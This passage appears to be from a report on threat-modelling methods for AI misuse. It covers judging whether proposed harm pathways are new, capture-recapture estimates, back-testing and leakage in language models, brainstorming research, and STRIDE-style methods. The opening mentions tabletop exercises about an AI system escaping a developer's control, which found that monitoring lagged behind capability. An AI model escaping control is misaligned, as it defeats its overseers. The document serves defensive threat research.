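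A scenario can be useful even if it never happens. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were a misleading way to estimate probabilities, but accepted that they can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. In April and June 2025, IST ran tabletop exercises about an AI system escaping control at a leading developer. IST says the exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. IST is looking back on its own success, and the finding is broad, but the same weakness mattered in July 2026.

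Schneier has shown some interest in a middle course. In *Research on Movie-Plot Threats* (2009), he pointed readers to a paper by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger on deciding how much, if at all, a hypothetical threat should worry security planners. Jackson and Frelinger treat threats brainstormed by red teams as candidates to assess, so imagining an attack doesn't commit anyone to defending against it.

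A team can look for the general weakness by removing details from a scenario one at a time and checking whether the harm could still follow. In the Arup fraud, the team can remove the video meeting, then the imitated executive, then the AI, and still have an employee who can send a large sum before anyone at headquarters questions it. This version is duller than the original but at least as probable, because removing details can't make a scenario less likely. The Istanbul forecasters broke this rule. A client firm can fix the weakness by confirming each payment with a phone call. The voice-model company still needs the longer version, because the shorter one gives it nothing to test.

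## How to tell whether a pathway is new

Contests, workshops and pre-mortems produce many proposals, and many of these repeat each other or restate something the developer already knows. Which ones count as new depends on what the reviewer compares them with.

A proposed pathway is new to the pathway register if no entry describes it, new to the organisation if nobody there knew about it, and new to the published literature if no publication describes it. A pathway is often new by one of these standards but not by another. At the voice-model company, the reseller's exemption from identity checks was missing from the register, but the sales manager knew about it. The weakness of banks' automated voice checks was missing from the company's threat model, although it was public knowledge.

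A developer looking for gaps should mainly check whether a pathway is in the register, since its evaluators won't test a pathway just because a colleague or a stranger has thought of it. The other standards help explain why the pathway was missing. If someone at the company already knew about it, staff need an easier way to speak up, and if it had been published, someone should have been following the literature. Novelty in the literature also matters to a researcher who claims that a method produces original ideas, but it is the hardest to establish because a search may miss a published pathway by using the wrong terms.

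One part of an organisation can also know something the rest does not, as happened at OpenAI before the July 2026 attack. Anyone applying the organisational standard should therefore ask several departments and search old incident reports.

### When a proposal is only a variant

Changing one detail of a known pathway produces one that nobody has written down, so a practical test of whether a pathway is new is whether accepting the proposal would change an evaluation, a threshold or a safeguard. If it would change none of these, the proposal is a variant, and the team can note it under the existing entry.

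Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, suggest a similar rule for failures found when a developer tests an AI system before release. The developer can set a list of categories in advance and count a failure as new if its category has not appeared before. It can also count a failure as new if existing fixes would not address it. The second method suits threat models better, because a developer cannot list categories for harms that nobody has imagined.

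| Proposal to the voice-model company | What it would change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The group telephones as the firm's lawyer instead of an executive | Nothing; the telephone test covers it | Variant |
| The group imitates a customer to a bank's automated voice check | The evaluation, because human listeners can't stand in for software | New |
| The group uses software to call 50,000 households as a relative | The threshold, because even a 2% acceptance rate would mean 1,000 deceived households | New |
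| A reseller's customers clone voices without any identity check | The safeguard, which has to cover resellers | New |

This test also works for pathways the team has wrongly ruled out. A careful company would have listed the faked video meeting in its 2023 register but dismissed it because staff would notice. Someone who compared only the wording would have rejected a proposal about fake meetings as a duplicate. But if the proposal gave good reason to think staff would be fooled, the company would have needed to test live imitation, so the proposal should count as new.

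The test works badly when the existing entries are vague. If the register lists only "criminals may misuse cloned voices", almost every proposal looks like a variant. Judges should therefore name the test or safeguard that covers a proposal, and ask whether a good result on that test would be any evidence about the proposal. They should also record the name, because if the company later drops the safeguard, the variants that relied on it become open pathways.

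### Novelty, plausibility and severity

A pathway can be new without being plausible, and the most dangerous pathway in the register may be an old one. The best evidence against treating originality as a merit comes from product design. In *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, Kornish and Ulrich (2011) studied five sets of ideas for products and businesses, 1,368 in total, from students and mid-career professionals on their courses. Classmates rated how good each idea was. In five of ten statistical tests, ideas that resembled many others got higher ratings, and the other five tests showed no significant relationship. Kornish and Ulrich suggest that a repeated idea may meet a need that many people have. Repeated attack ideas deserve attention too, as the entries to OpenAI's contest showed.

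These were classmates' opinions about products, so they can't show how novelty and danger are related. They are still a good reason to score novelty, plausibility and severity separately. Different people may also be best placed to give each score. For example, someone who knows the register could score novelty, and a practitioner could score plausibility.

### A judging procedure

Before the exercise starts, the organiser should save a dated, read-only copy of the register. People who read a good proposal easily come to feel that they knew it all along, so the organiser needs this copy to check whether the pathway was already listed.

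Someone outside the panel then rewrites every proposal in the same format and removes the names of the proposer and the method. The rewriting is needed because a language model's prose or a workshop's jargon can reveal the source even after the names are removed. The judges in Gallop's torpedo study were also not told which method was used.

Several experts should score the proposals separately before they discuss them. Comparing every pair takes too long when there are many proposals. One of Kornish and Ulrich's sets had 290 ideas, which makes 41,905 pairs. They estimated that covering all five sets, with three raters per pair and 15 seconds per judgement, would take 2,500 hours. Instead, they gave each rater a list of about 80 ideas and asked them to group similar ideas, then identify any that were "identical or essentially identical". The lists overlapped so that each pair appeared on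 about four of them.

Kornish and Ulrich's raters disagreed about what "identical" meant, and one put 49 ideas into a single group. The researchers discarded the largest groups and reported results at two levels of agreement. A set of 311 ideas about classroom technology contained 216 unique ones if half the raters had to call a pair identical, and 271 if 70% had to. Chains of matching pairs also linked unlike ideas, in one case an umbrella for a backpack and a sleeve for a coffee cup, so the researchers counted a group as one idea only if every idea in it matched every other.

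A panel should report how far its members agreed, and a simple percentage can flatter them. Suppose two judges read 40 proposals, each calls eight of them new, and they agree on 34. That is 85% agreement, but judges who picked eight at random would agree on 68%, because 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that allows for chance, gives

κ = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53,

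where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These judges agreed on only five of the 11 proposals that either of them called new. Kornish and Ulrich's own claim of high agreement has this weakness. They averaged over all pairs, and in one set about 74% of the pairs had no similarity at all, so much of the agreement was about easy cases.

As in a workshop, the panel should record which proposals it rejected and why. It should also record how many times each pathway came up, since the estimates below depend on the repeats.

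### How many pathways remain unfound

Two teams that search separately can estimate how much both have missed. Suppose team A lists 20 pathways, team B lists 15, and six appear on both lists. Team B found six of team A's 20, or 30%. If team B is equally likely to find any pathway, its 15 are about 30% of everything there is to find, so the total is

20 × 15 / 6 = 50.

The teams have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different pathways, which leaves about 21 that neither has found. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture because they use it to estimate the size of an animal population by marking one catch and counting the marked animals in the next.

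The estimate of 50 is probably too low because some pathways are much more obvious than others. Both teams tend to list the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Suppose there are 100 pathways, ten obvious and 90 obscure. Team A finds eight of the obvious ones and 12 of the obscure ones, and team B finds six and nine. On average they will share 8 × 6 / 10 = 4.8 obvious pathways and 12 × 9 / 90 = 1.2 obscure ones, for a total of six. The lists have the same lengths and overlap as before, but 71 pathways remain unfound instead of 21.

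The formula can also give too high a total. A team of payment clerks and a team of speech researchers, for example, may find few of the same pathways because they know different things. If they find none in common, the formula gives no answer. The estimate is also unstable when the numbers are small. Seven shared pathways would have given a total of 43 and five would have given 60, so one disputed judgement about a variant can move the estimate by ten. *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (Thelin, Petersson and Runeson, 2002) recommends reporting a range instead of a single figure.

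Software engineers have used the method for decades to estimate how many faults remain in a program or document. In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills planted artificial faults in programs and counted how many the testers found. Critics objected that planted faults are easier to find than real ones. Later researchers compared what several inspectors found in the same document.

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues checked such estimates against documents whose faults were already known. Professionals at a NASA centre had inspected requirements for satellite ground software, a cash machine and a parking garage, and the researchers recombined their results to simulate inspections with different numbers of inspectors. The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was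 accurate enough to use. With four or five, the versions that allowed for some faults being easier to find than others had a median error of 5% to 16%.

This is encouraging for anyone who can recruit at least four separate searchers, but it is also a reason not to rely on teams A and B alone. The known faults in the NASA documents were those that people discovered later in development. The comparison leaves out any faults that nobody noticed, so the true underestimate may be larger. Threat modellers can't make even this check, because no later stage of development reveals the pathways they missed. The number of pathways also grows as AI systems improve, whereas the number of faults in a finished document is fixed. Even within software engineering, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found many evaluations of the method but too little experience of using it.

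Kornish and Ulrich applied the same reasoning to ideas. They assumed that the chance of a new idea falls steadily as ideas accumulate. If T is the total number of ideas available, the expected number of different ideas among N proposals is

u = T × (1 − e^(−N/T)).

One set of 290 proposals contained 271 different ideas, which gives an estimated total of about 2,100 ideas, with a 95% range from 1,333 to 3,333. The estimates for the five sets ran from about 1,100 to 2,700. Dropping the assumption that every idea was equally likely raised all five estimates, as expected from the argument about obvious pathways.

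The totals depend heavily on how finely someone divides ideas. When Kornish and Ulrich grouped the same 290 proposals by the need they addressed, they counted 147 groups and estimated a total of 225. With broader categories, they counted 88 and estimated 103. A team that used broad categories could conclude that it had found nearly everything while most of the specific pathways were still missing. The estimates also cover only what "comparable idea generators" would eventually produce, so the 21 unfound pathways are ones that people like teams A and B could find. The total excludes pathways that such people would never think of.

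### The chance that the next proposal is new

An organiser deciding whether to continue may care more about whether another hour of searching will produce anything new than about the total. If 12 pathways have been proposed only once among 40 proposals, the chance that the next proposal is new is about 12/40, or 30%.

Any of the 40 proposals could have arrived last, and it would then have been new only if nobody else had proposed the same pathway. That is true of 12 of them, so the estimated chance that the next proposal is new is 12 in 40, or 30%. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, who had worked on it while breaking Enigma codes. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing and points out that dividing 1 by the chance gives the expected wait for something new. At 30%, the organiser should expect to read three or four more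 proposals to find a new pathway.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) uses the same fraction to estimate how many users will meet an unknown software fault. It shows that the estimate is slightly too high on average, because some items seen once are common ones that happened to come up only once. In a simulation with 20 equally common faults and 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3% and the true figure was 27.7%. The estimate is an upper bound only on average. It fell below the true figure in 47% of samples in the same simulation, so an organiser should treat an estimate of 30% as a fair guess with no safety margin.

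The calculation relies on repeated proposals. If someone deletes the duplicates first, every pathway appears once and the estimate is 100%. People also have to propose pathways separately, because if they hear each other's ideas they will avoid repeating them, and the search will seem more productive than it is.

An organiser who recalculates after every proposal and stops when the figure looks low will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. Li and colleagues designed a bound that remains valid however often someone checks it. They tested it on records of 5,001 AI coding agent sessions, in which they identified 538 categories of failure. With accurate labels, it took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of an unseen failure in the next session was below 10%. A workshop that yields 40 proposals can't provide that kind of assurance.

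A low chance of novelty also applies only to the source of the sample, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas stress. If the reports come from users, the fraction estimates what users will meet, but if they come from a program that feeds software random inputs, it estimates only what that program will find. Proposals come from the people or models doing the searching, so a figure of 5% would mean that this source is running out of ideas, not that only 5% of future harms will be surprises. Changing the method or the participants may push the figure up again.

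### Back-testing and the leak of hindsight

Back-testing tries to show whether the proposals anticipate real harm, which none of these estimates can do. The organiser picks a date before a known event, gives people or models documents written before that date, and asks them to search for gaps. Judges then check whether the proposals include the pathways to harms that became public afterwards.

The organiser should choose those harms by a rule, such as taking every AI-assisted fraud above a certain loss that police reported in a given year. Choosing memorable cases makes it too easy to favour a method. The organiser must also decide in advance how closely a scenario has to match a harm, since a judge who knows about Arup will be tempted to count the Oxford workshop's chatbot scenario as a full match.

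Knowledge of the outcome can influence a back-test at every stage. For example, the people who checked who had foreseen the July 2026 attack already knew how it ended, and they back-tested only that one event. Participants can't set aside what they remember about an event, so the organiser should use obscure cases and ask afterwards whether anyone recognised them.

The choice of topic can give the answer away too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who knows the test is taking place in 2025 can work out that the answer isn't yes, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Questions written after the event are often far too specific, such as one that asked whether someone would find a body in a bin on a particular block of a Detroit street. A back-test question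 about finance employees and video meetings would give away just as much. It would be better to ask about voice fraud in general and include other topics where nothing notable happened.

Later events can influence web search results even when the search has a date limit. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded anything after late 2018, the results still featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. A fixed archive of reliably dated documents is safer.

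Language models are harder to isolate than people because their training data may describe the event. Developers publish a cutoff date for the training data, but Paleka and colleagues found it unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When told its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November, though it may have guessed this from earlier reports. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only events from after the model's release. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore what it learned after a given date also fails, because models can't reliably identify when they learned something.

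Even a little leaked knowledge can distort a score. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) assume that leakage moves a forecast part of the way towards the true outcome. If it moves the forecast halfway, the error halves and the squared error, which is what forecasters usually score, falls to a quarter. Half the leaked information therefore gives 75% of the full unfair gain. That figure applies to probability forecasts, whereas a gap-finding exercise scores pathways. But Zhang and Stadie also conclude that leakage helps most where the outcome surprised people, and a back-test for gaps has to use those events.

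People often check for leakage by comparing a model's results before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions whose answers emerged after their cutoffs, and the check still wrongly indicated leakage in four of them, because models can legitimately do better on questions about the months close to the cutoff. They therefore add an older model that was trained before any of the answers emerged. Suppose a new model proposes 60% of the harms from before its cutoff and 40% of those from after it, while the older model proposes 35% and 25%. The new model's score drops 20 points and the older model's drops 10, so about 10 points of the new model's pre-cutoff score probably come from leakage. This works only if both models' scores would otherwise fall at the same rate, and an older model that is too weak to show any decline will make the leakage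 look larger than it is.

Paleka and colleagues consider it best to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the answers. A developer can do this with little effort by sealing each method's proposals alongside the frozen register, then opening them after a few years to see which of the harms that have since occurred were among them. The results will arrive too late for the models now in testing, but nobody taking part can know the outcome in advance.

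## Whether people find more ideas together or alone

The estimates of how many pathways remain unfound work only if people search separately, but many gap-finding exercises have everyone talk in one room. Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive, popularised this format as brainstorming. He told people to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome strange ones, build on others' ideas and criticise nothing. In 1957 he claimed that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

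Taylor, Berry and Block tested this claim in 1958. Their participants brainstormed for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. The researchers then pooled the lists of four people who had worked alone, counting any repeated idea once. Psychologists call these four people a nominal group, and its score is what four people would produce if talking neither helped nor hindered them. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real groups, roughly the reverse of the ratio Osborn had claimed.

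Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, list 22 experiments of this kind. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference. Most participants in this research are students, but Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad (1963), in *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples*, studied 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff at the company now called 3M. The nominal groups produced more ideas there too.

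The evidence on quality is less clear. Nominal groups did better in all six studies that added up the quality ratings of every idea, but a longer list gets a higher total even if its ideas are ordinary. Studies that measured average quality, or counted good or original ideas, gave no consistent result.

### Why talking costs ideas

The loss has three common explanations. People in a group may leave the work to others (free riding), keep ideas to themselves for fear of being judged, or lose ideas while waiting for their turn to speak (production blocking). Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find out which matters most.

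One experiment tested free riding by telling some German high-school students that their output would be assessed individually, and others that only the pooled output would be assessed. Individual assessment raised the real groups' average from about 24 ideas to 32. But nominal groups, whose members worked alone, produced about 65 ideas under pooled assessment and 84 under individual assessment, so free riding did not explain most of the gap between real and nominal groups.

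Fear of judgement clearly affected students working alone. Their average on one topic fell from about 63 ideas to 31 when they believed that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror. If group members already feared one another's judgement, adding judges should have hurt them less than it hurt people working alone. Diehl and Stroebe found no significant difference of this kind, but they had only two groups in each condition and could easily have missed a real difference.

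The last experiment isolated the effect of waiting to speak. Sixty students discussed how to reduce unemployment. Some sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when another member of their "group" was speaking, and they had to stay silent until the lights went out.

| Condition | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Talking in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing one another | 38 |
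| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing nothing | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | 103 |
| Working alone | 106 |

Having to wait for a turn, known as production blocking, cut output by about half, even for people who couldn't hear anyone else. In a 1992 master's thesis, *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking*, 171 students in groups of three produced more ideas when there was less blocking, while evaluation by outsiders had no significant effect.

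A longer meeting may not solve the problem, because the people in the shared room talked for only 73% of the available time. Diehl and Stroebe suspect that people waiting to speak can't develop new ideas because they can hold only a few in mind at once. They suggest letting people write their ideas down.

Mullen, Johnson and Salas questioned this explanation in 1991. They combined the earlier studies in a meta-analysis and found larger losses in bigger groups, when an experimenter was in the room, and when people spoke their ideas aloud instead of writing them. They thought social causes, such as self-consciousness, explained this pattern better than waiting did. Stroebe and Diehl replied that the analysis could not support that conclusion. Their argument seems stronger, because they had varied the waiting directly, whereas a meta-analysis compares studies that differ in many ways at once.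 Either explanation gives organisers reason to keep groups small and have people write their ideas down.

### What discussion can add

Osborn's supporters say that groups are valuable because people improve one another's suggestions, which a count of ideas doesn't measure. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, tested this by measuring the quality of the best ideas as well as the number of ideas. They asked 44 students, all trained in generating ideas, to invent products for the student market. On one task, the students worked together in groups of four for 30 minutes. On another, they worked alone for 10 minutes and then in a group for 20. Afterwards each group chose its five best ideas, and a panel of business students rated every idea for commercial value.

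| Average, adjusted for differences between groups and raters | Alone first, then together | Together throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 28.5 | 11.8 |
| Value of all ideas (1 to 10) | 4.79 | 4.52 |
| Value of the five best ideas | 6.03 | 5.18 |
| Value of the five ideas the group chose | 4.63 | 4.77 |

Groups whose members first worked alone for ten minutes had more than twice as many ideas, and their best ideas were clearly better. They then lost most of this advantage when they chose among their ideas, and the small difference in the last row could be due to chance. The ideas these groups chose did score better when potential customers rated them instead, but the lead was much smaller than before the groups chose.

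Girotra and colleagues also scored how closely each idea resembled the one just before it. Ideas from people who worked together throughout were more similar to the previous idea. This similarity did not make them better, and on one measure it made them worse. In a gap-finding exercise, the first pathway somebody reads out may likewise influence the ones that follow. The score is a crude measure of building on ideas, though, because it does not capture combining two suggestions made 15 minutes apart or repairing a flaw in one.

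The result should also be treated with some caution because an earlier version of the same paper seems to have reached the opposite conclusion. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From* reported that working together as a team "significantly outperforms" the mixed format on the best ideas, given equal time. The finding that people produce more ideas when they start alone has far more support than the finding about the best ideas.

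Mixed expertise is a better reason for discussion than the general claim that people build on each other's ideas. The speech researcher and the payment clerk each know only half of what makes a faked meeting plausible, and pooling lists they wrote separately doesn't combine what they know. The experiments on students don't test this, because any participant knew enough about dormitory furniture or unemployment to come up with a complete idea alone. The argument justifies holding a discussion at some point, but not starting with one.

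Written exchange might offer the benefits of both formats, because people can all write at once, on paper or on networked computers, and read each other's ideas when they choose. A review by Stroebe and Diehl found that even the most successful remedies for blocking only brought group members up to the level of people working alone. But a later review, *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel, 2014), reports that other people's ideas can be stimulating once nobody has to wait. Researchers have disputed whether the gains from computers are real, as the title of *Research Note. The Illusion of Electronic Brainstorming Productivity* suggests. Written exchange therefore looks safe, but it probably won't do much better than separate lists.

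### Choosing among the ideas

A long list of ideas is useful only if somebody picks the right ones. In *From Quantity to Quality*, Rietzschel (2005) asked 138 students, in sets of three, to suggest improvements to teaching in their psychology department. Sets whose members worked alone averaged 57 ideas in total, compared with 27 for sets that talked together. They also produced 13 good ideas, meaning ideas above average in both originality and feasibility, compared with four. Each group that had talked then picked its four best ideas together, while each person who had worked alone picked four from their own list.

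The chosen ideas were about as good as the average idea on the list. *Productivity is not enough* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006), the published version of the experiment, concludes that selection was not significantly better than chance. Groups with more good ideas to choose from did not choose better ones. Rietzschel describes two similar studies with conflicting results. Putman and Paulus (2003) found that people who had listed ideas alone later chose more original ones as a group, while Faure (2004) found no such advantage.

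People also tend to prefer feasible ideas to original ones, according to Stroebe and colleagues. That preference is reasonable for someone improving a psychology course, but it could be harmful in a search for gaps. In 2023, a team that picked the "best" pathways from its list might have kept the cloned telephone call and dropped the live video meeting because the meeting seemed too difficult to carry out.

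The participants did not notice the problem. In Rietzschel's experiment, people who talked in groups were more satisfied with the ideas they chose than people who worked alone, although the ideas were no better. Stroebe and Diehl use the term "illusion of group effectivity" for the general belief that discussion is a good way to produce ideas. Favourable feedback from workshop participants is therefore poor evidence that they found much.

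### A half-day session

These results suggest a session in which people write alone, talk in pairs and then score alone. The voice-model company could run it with eight people in three and a half hours.

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | The organiser describes what the voice model can do, without giving any sample pathways |
| 10–40 | Everyone silently writes pathways on cards, naming the actor, the target and the step where the AI helps |
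| 40–70 | People take a break while two assistants post the cards, group the duplicates and record how often each pathway came up |
| 70–110 | Everyone reads the posted cards, then writes alone again in response to one category of prompt at a time |
| 110–170 | Pairs with different jobs combine and repair pathways, changing partners every 20 minutes |
| 170–210 | Each person scores the pathways alone, and the organiser collects the scores without discussion |

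The organiser leaves out sample pathways because people may copy them, as entrants to OpenAI's contest may have done. For the same reason, the company should not show its threat model until the break.

Thirty minutes of silence will feel long, and many participants will run out of pathways before the end, which is why prompts come later. In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, people had offered more than 90% of their ideas within about 12 minutes, though a pathway takes longer to write than a suggestion about unemployment. Bond, Carlson and Keeney reported in 2008 that people who list their own objectives for a decision leave out some that they recognise as important once they see them. Participants may likewise know about a pathway but not think of it until they see a prompt such as "people who used to work here", "software that checks identity" or "customers we reach through another company".

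Each participant should start with a different category so that the same category doesn't always come last and get the least attention. Stroebe and colleagues report that exploring one category in depth makes ideas more original, which is a reason to hand out the prompts one at a time and spend several minutes on each. The prompts can mislead as the mechanics' fault tree did, because participants get no prompt for a category that was left out. One prompt should therefore be "What do the other prompts leave out?"

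The discussion uses pairs because the only experiments in which talking did not reduce the number of ideas had groups of two. In a pair, nobody has to wait long to speak. Each person should also keep a pad to write down ideas that come while the other is talking. The organiser can give the pairs a specific task, such as finding two cards that would be more dangerous together or stating which assumption a card contradicts. The clerk and the speech researcher could come up with the faked meeting together at this stage.

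Scoring comes last because thinking about it earlier can slow a discussion down. When Rietzschel gave groups the instructions for choosing ideas along with the instructions for generating them, they produced 0.8 ideas a minute instead of 1.3. People working alone did not slow down. People score individually because Girotra and colleagues found that the rankings people gave their own ideas when alone matched the panel's ratings better than the rankings groups agreed on.

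Because selection is this unreliable, the organiser should send every distinct pathway to the blind judges described in the previous section, and use the participants' scores only to decide which ones the judges read first. If there are too many for the judges to read, they should read a few low-scoring pathways picked at random as well as the highest-scoring ones.

### From students to experts

None of the experiments described here involved searching for a rare harm. Participants usually had 30 minutes or less, knew the topic from daily life and could produce dozens of ideas. They scored higher for listing more ideas, whereas an expert looking for gaps in a threat model may work for days and end up with one idea worth testing.

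Production blocking is the finding most likely to apply to experts, because they also have to take turns speaking. It may be worse for them, since workshops often have more than four people and an expert may take five minutes to explain a point. Poor selection of ideas is less certain to apply. Fraud investigators have seen which schemes succeed, so they may choose better than students who have never run a department. But nobody can check their choices against results when the harm has not yet happened.

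The other two causes could matter more at work than they did in the laboratory. Diehl and Stroebe say free riding had a small effect because suggesting ideas took little effort and the students had to stay until the end anyway. Writing out a harm pathway takes a lot of effort, so by the same reasoning more people would leave it to a colleague. The students also risked little by saying something foolish, whereas an engineer who criticises a manager's threat model may suffer for it later, which is the problem pre-mortems are meant to solve.

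Experts might therefore benefit either more or less than students do from working alone first. Little is lost either way, because the silent writing in this plan takes a little over an hour and everyone still gets to talk.

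## What comparisons between methods have found

The brainstorming experiments compare ways of arranging the same people. There is much less evidence about what a developer should ask those people to do. The Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed twelve ways of writing threat models for software and recommended none over the others. Its researchers had already compared three of the twelve directly and found that none was clearly best.

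### STRIDE, Security Cards and Persona non Grata

Software threat modelling has a narrower aim than AI threat modelling because analysts look only for ways to attack one system. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) describes three methods and a comparison of them that ran in 2015 and 2016.

STRIDE, which Microsoft uses, is the most systematic method. Analysts draw a diagram of how data moves between people, programs and databases. They then check it for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell the method's name: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying one's own actions), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining access one should not have). For example, an analyst checking a diagram of a company's payment procedure for spoofing would ask how somebody could pose as an executive.

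Security Cards, from the University of Washington, are meant to make people more inventive than a checklist does. Each card covers a topic from one of four groups: the attacker's motives, resources, and methods, and the effects on people. Participants sort the cards by how relevant and risky each topic is for their system, then brainstorm.

Teams using Persona non Grata, a method developed at DePaul University, invent an unwelcome user and work out that person's motives, goals and skills before considering any attack. Mead's example is Mike, a contractor who installed sewage equipment for a local authority, applied for a job there and was turned down. He wants sewage to leak into parks and rivers in a way that looks like a malfunction. Mead based Mike on a real case in Queensland in 2000, which ended in a conviction. A team applying the method to voice fraud might well think of a former employee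 who knows how the firm approves payments.

More than 250 people took part, from novices to professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to one of two systems, an aircraft maintenance application or a drone, then learned another method and applied it to the other system. This kept a strong team from improving the results of only one method, though habits from the first method may have affected how a team used the second. The table combines Mead's results with those in Carnegie Mellon University's *The Hybrid Threat Modeling Method*.

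| Method | Teams | Types of threat found by all its teams together | Consistency between teams | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 13 | Fewer than with Security Cards | Low; results depended on who was in the team | Few |
| Security Cards | 23 | Almost all | Low | Many |
| Persona non Grata | 17 | Only some | Highest | Few |

No method led individual teams to report a majority of the valid threats. Security Cards teams could still find "almost all" of them collectively, because the 23 teams found different threats.

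Whether a developer should prefer breadth or consistency therefore depends on how many teams it can use. Suppose there are 100 valid threats. With a consistent method, every team finds the same 30. With a varied method, each team finds 20 at random. The consistent method is better for a developer with one team. With two teams, the varied method yields about 36 different threats, and with four about 59, while the consistent method still yields 30.

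Part of the cards' advantage may also come from the number of teams. If each team has a 10% chance of reporting some obscure threat, the chance that at least one team reports it is about 75% with 13 teams (1 − 0.9¹³) and 91% with 23. The number of teams can't explain Persona non Grata's narrowness, since more teams used it than used STRIDE.

The researchers' measure of success is a bigger problem for anyone looking for gaps. They mainly counted how many of the threat types listed by professionals also appeared in the teams' reports. Some methods produced many types that were not on the professionals' list, and Mead says these "may be false positives or just unusual". The university's account says without qualification that Security Cards produced many false positives. If these are the same items, as seems likely, the proposals most relevant to a search for gaps counted against the method,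 and nobody established which of them were real.

The researchers then built a hybrid, described in *Hybrid Thread Modeling Method* (Mead, Shull and colleagues, 2020). Participants brainstorm with the cards, discard the personas that seem unlikely or have no realistic attack, and write up the rest in a standard form. The design is sensible, but a team that discarded unlikely attackers in 2023 would have missed the faked video meeting. Evidence that the hybrid does better is missing. *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning* (Mead, 2021) reports a trial on a medium-sized real project, but the researchers adapted the method to the managers' interests and could draw no general conclusions.

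### How much STRIDE users missed

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, measured what people overlook when they use STRIDE. Over three years, 57 master's students in computer science analysed a system for publishing newspapers online. They worked in teams of three to five and could consult a catalogue of threats, arranged as trees for each of the six STRIDE categories. Two security experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the system, then checked each report against those threats. In the third year, when the system already had some security controls, one expert did the checking.

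The teams missed 64% of the applicable threats in the first two years and 69% in the third. Between 19% and 24% of the threats they reported were wrong. In the first two years they averaged 25 hours on the whole task, and finding one correct threat took about 33 minutes, not counting the time to write it up.

Results varied widely between teams. In the first two years, one team found 53 of its 55 applicable threats and another found eight of 60. The best team had the smallest diagram, with seven elements, which may have given it more time for each element. It also reported the most wrong threats. Teams that spent longer did not find more threats. Most students considered the method easy, but Scandariato and colleagues think the students did not realise how many threats they were missing. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more.

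Every threat the students overlooked was in the catalogue they had been told to use. They didn't get through it, apparently because it was too long; the trees for denial of service alone had 20 entries. The 64% figure is therefore better evidence of what happens when a team works through a long table by hand, as in morphological analysis, than of failures of imagination. It supports assigning cells of the table to particular people or models instead of hoping that a team will cover them all.

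The scoring also made it impossible to find a real gap, because a threat counted as correct only if it matched an entry in the catalogue. A realistic attack missing from the catalogue would have counted as an error. There may have been few such attacks, since the usual faults in the category with the most errors were vagueness, unrealistic attacks and misread assumptions.

In the third year, the researchers compared what four teams wrote before and after using STRIDE. When first asked to specify how the system should establish who its users are, all four teams assumed that some check existed. After the STRIDE analysis, they specified the check in detail, and often also asked how the system could prove its own identity to customers, to protect them from scams. For payments, the equivalent question is how an executive proves who he is to the clerk. There was no comparison group, and a second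 attempt at any task tends to be better than the first. Still, the specifications improved on a point the teams had previously taken for granted.

Professionals may do better than students. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) describes a study by Stevens and colleagues in which 25 practitioners used a technique borrowed from military strategy, with very accurate results. But accuracy shows only that the threats they reported were right, not how many they missed. The students had also received three lectures and a four-hour supervised session, which is reportedly more training than most practitioners at Microsoft get.

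### Ranking before or after the search

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in industry. In one, participants considered risk from the start and so concentrated on what mattered most. In the other, they listed threats first and ranked them at the end. The first group found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether each attack was feasible. The second group found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The study found no difference in productivity, which makes sense if the first group's extra threats took extra time.

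Finding twice as many serious threats is a good reason to start with risk in an ordinary security review. It is a weaker reason in a search for gaps, because the people whose judgement is in question set the priorities. A developer could give most teams the risk-first instructions and ask one team to list every threat they can think of before ranking any.

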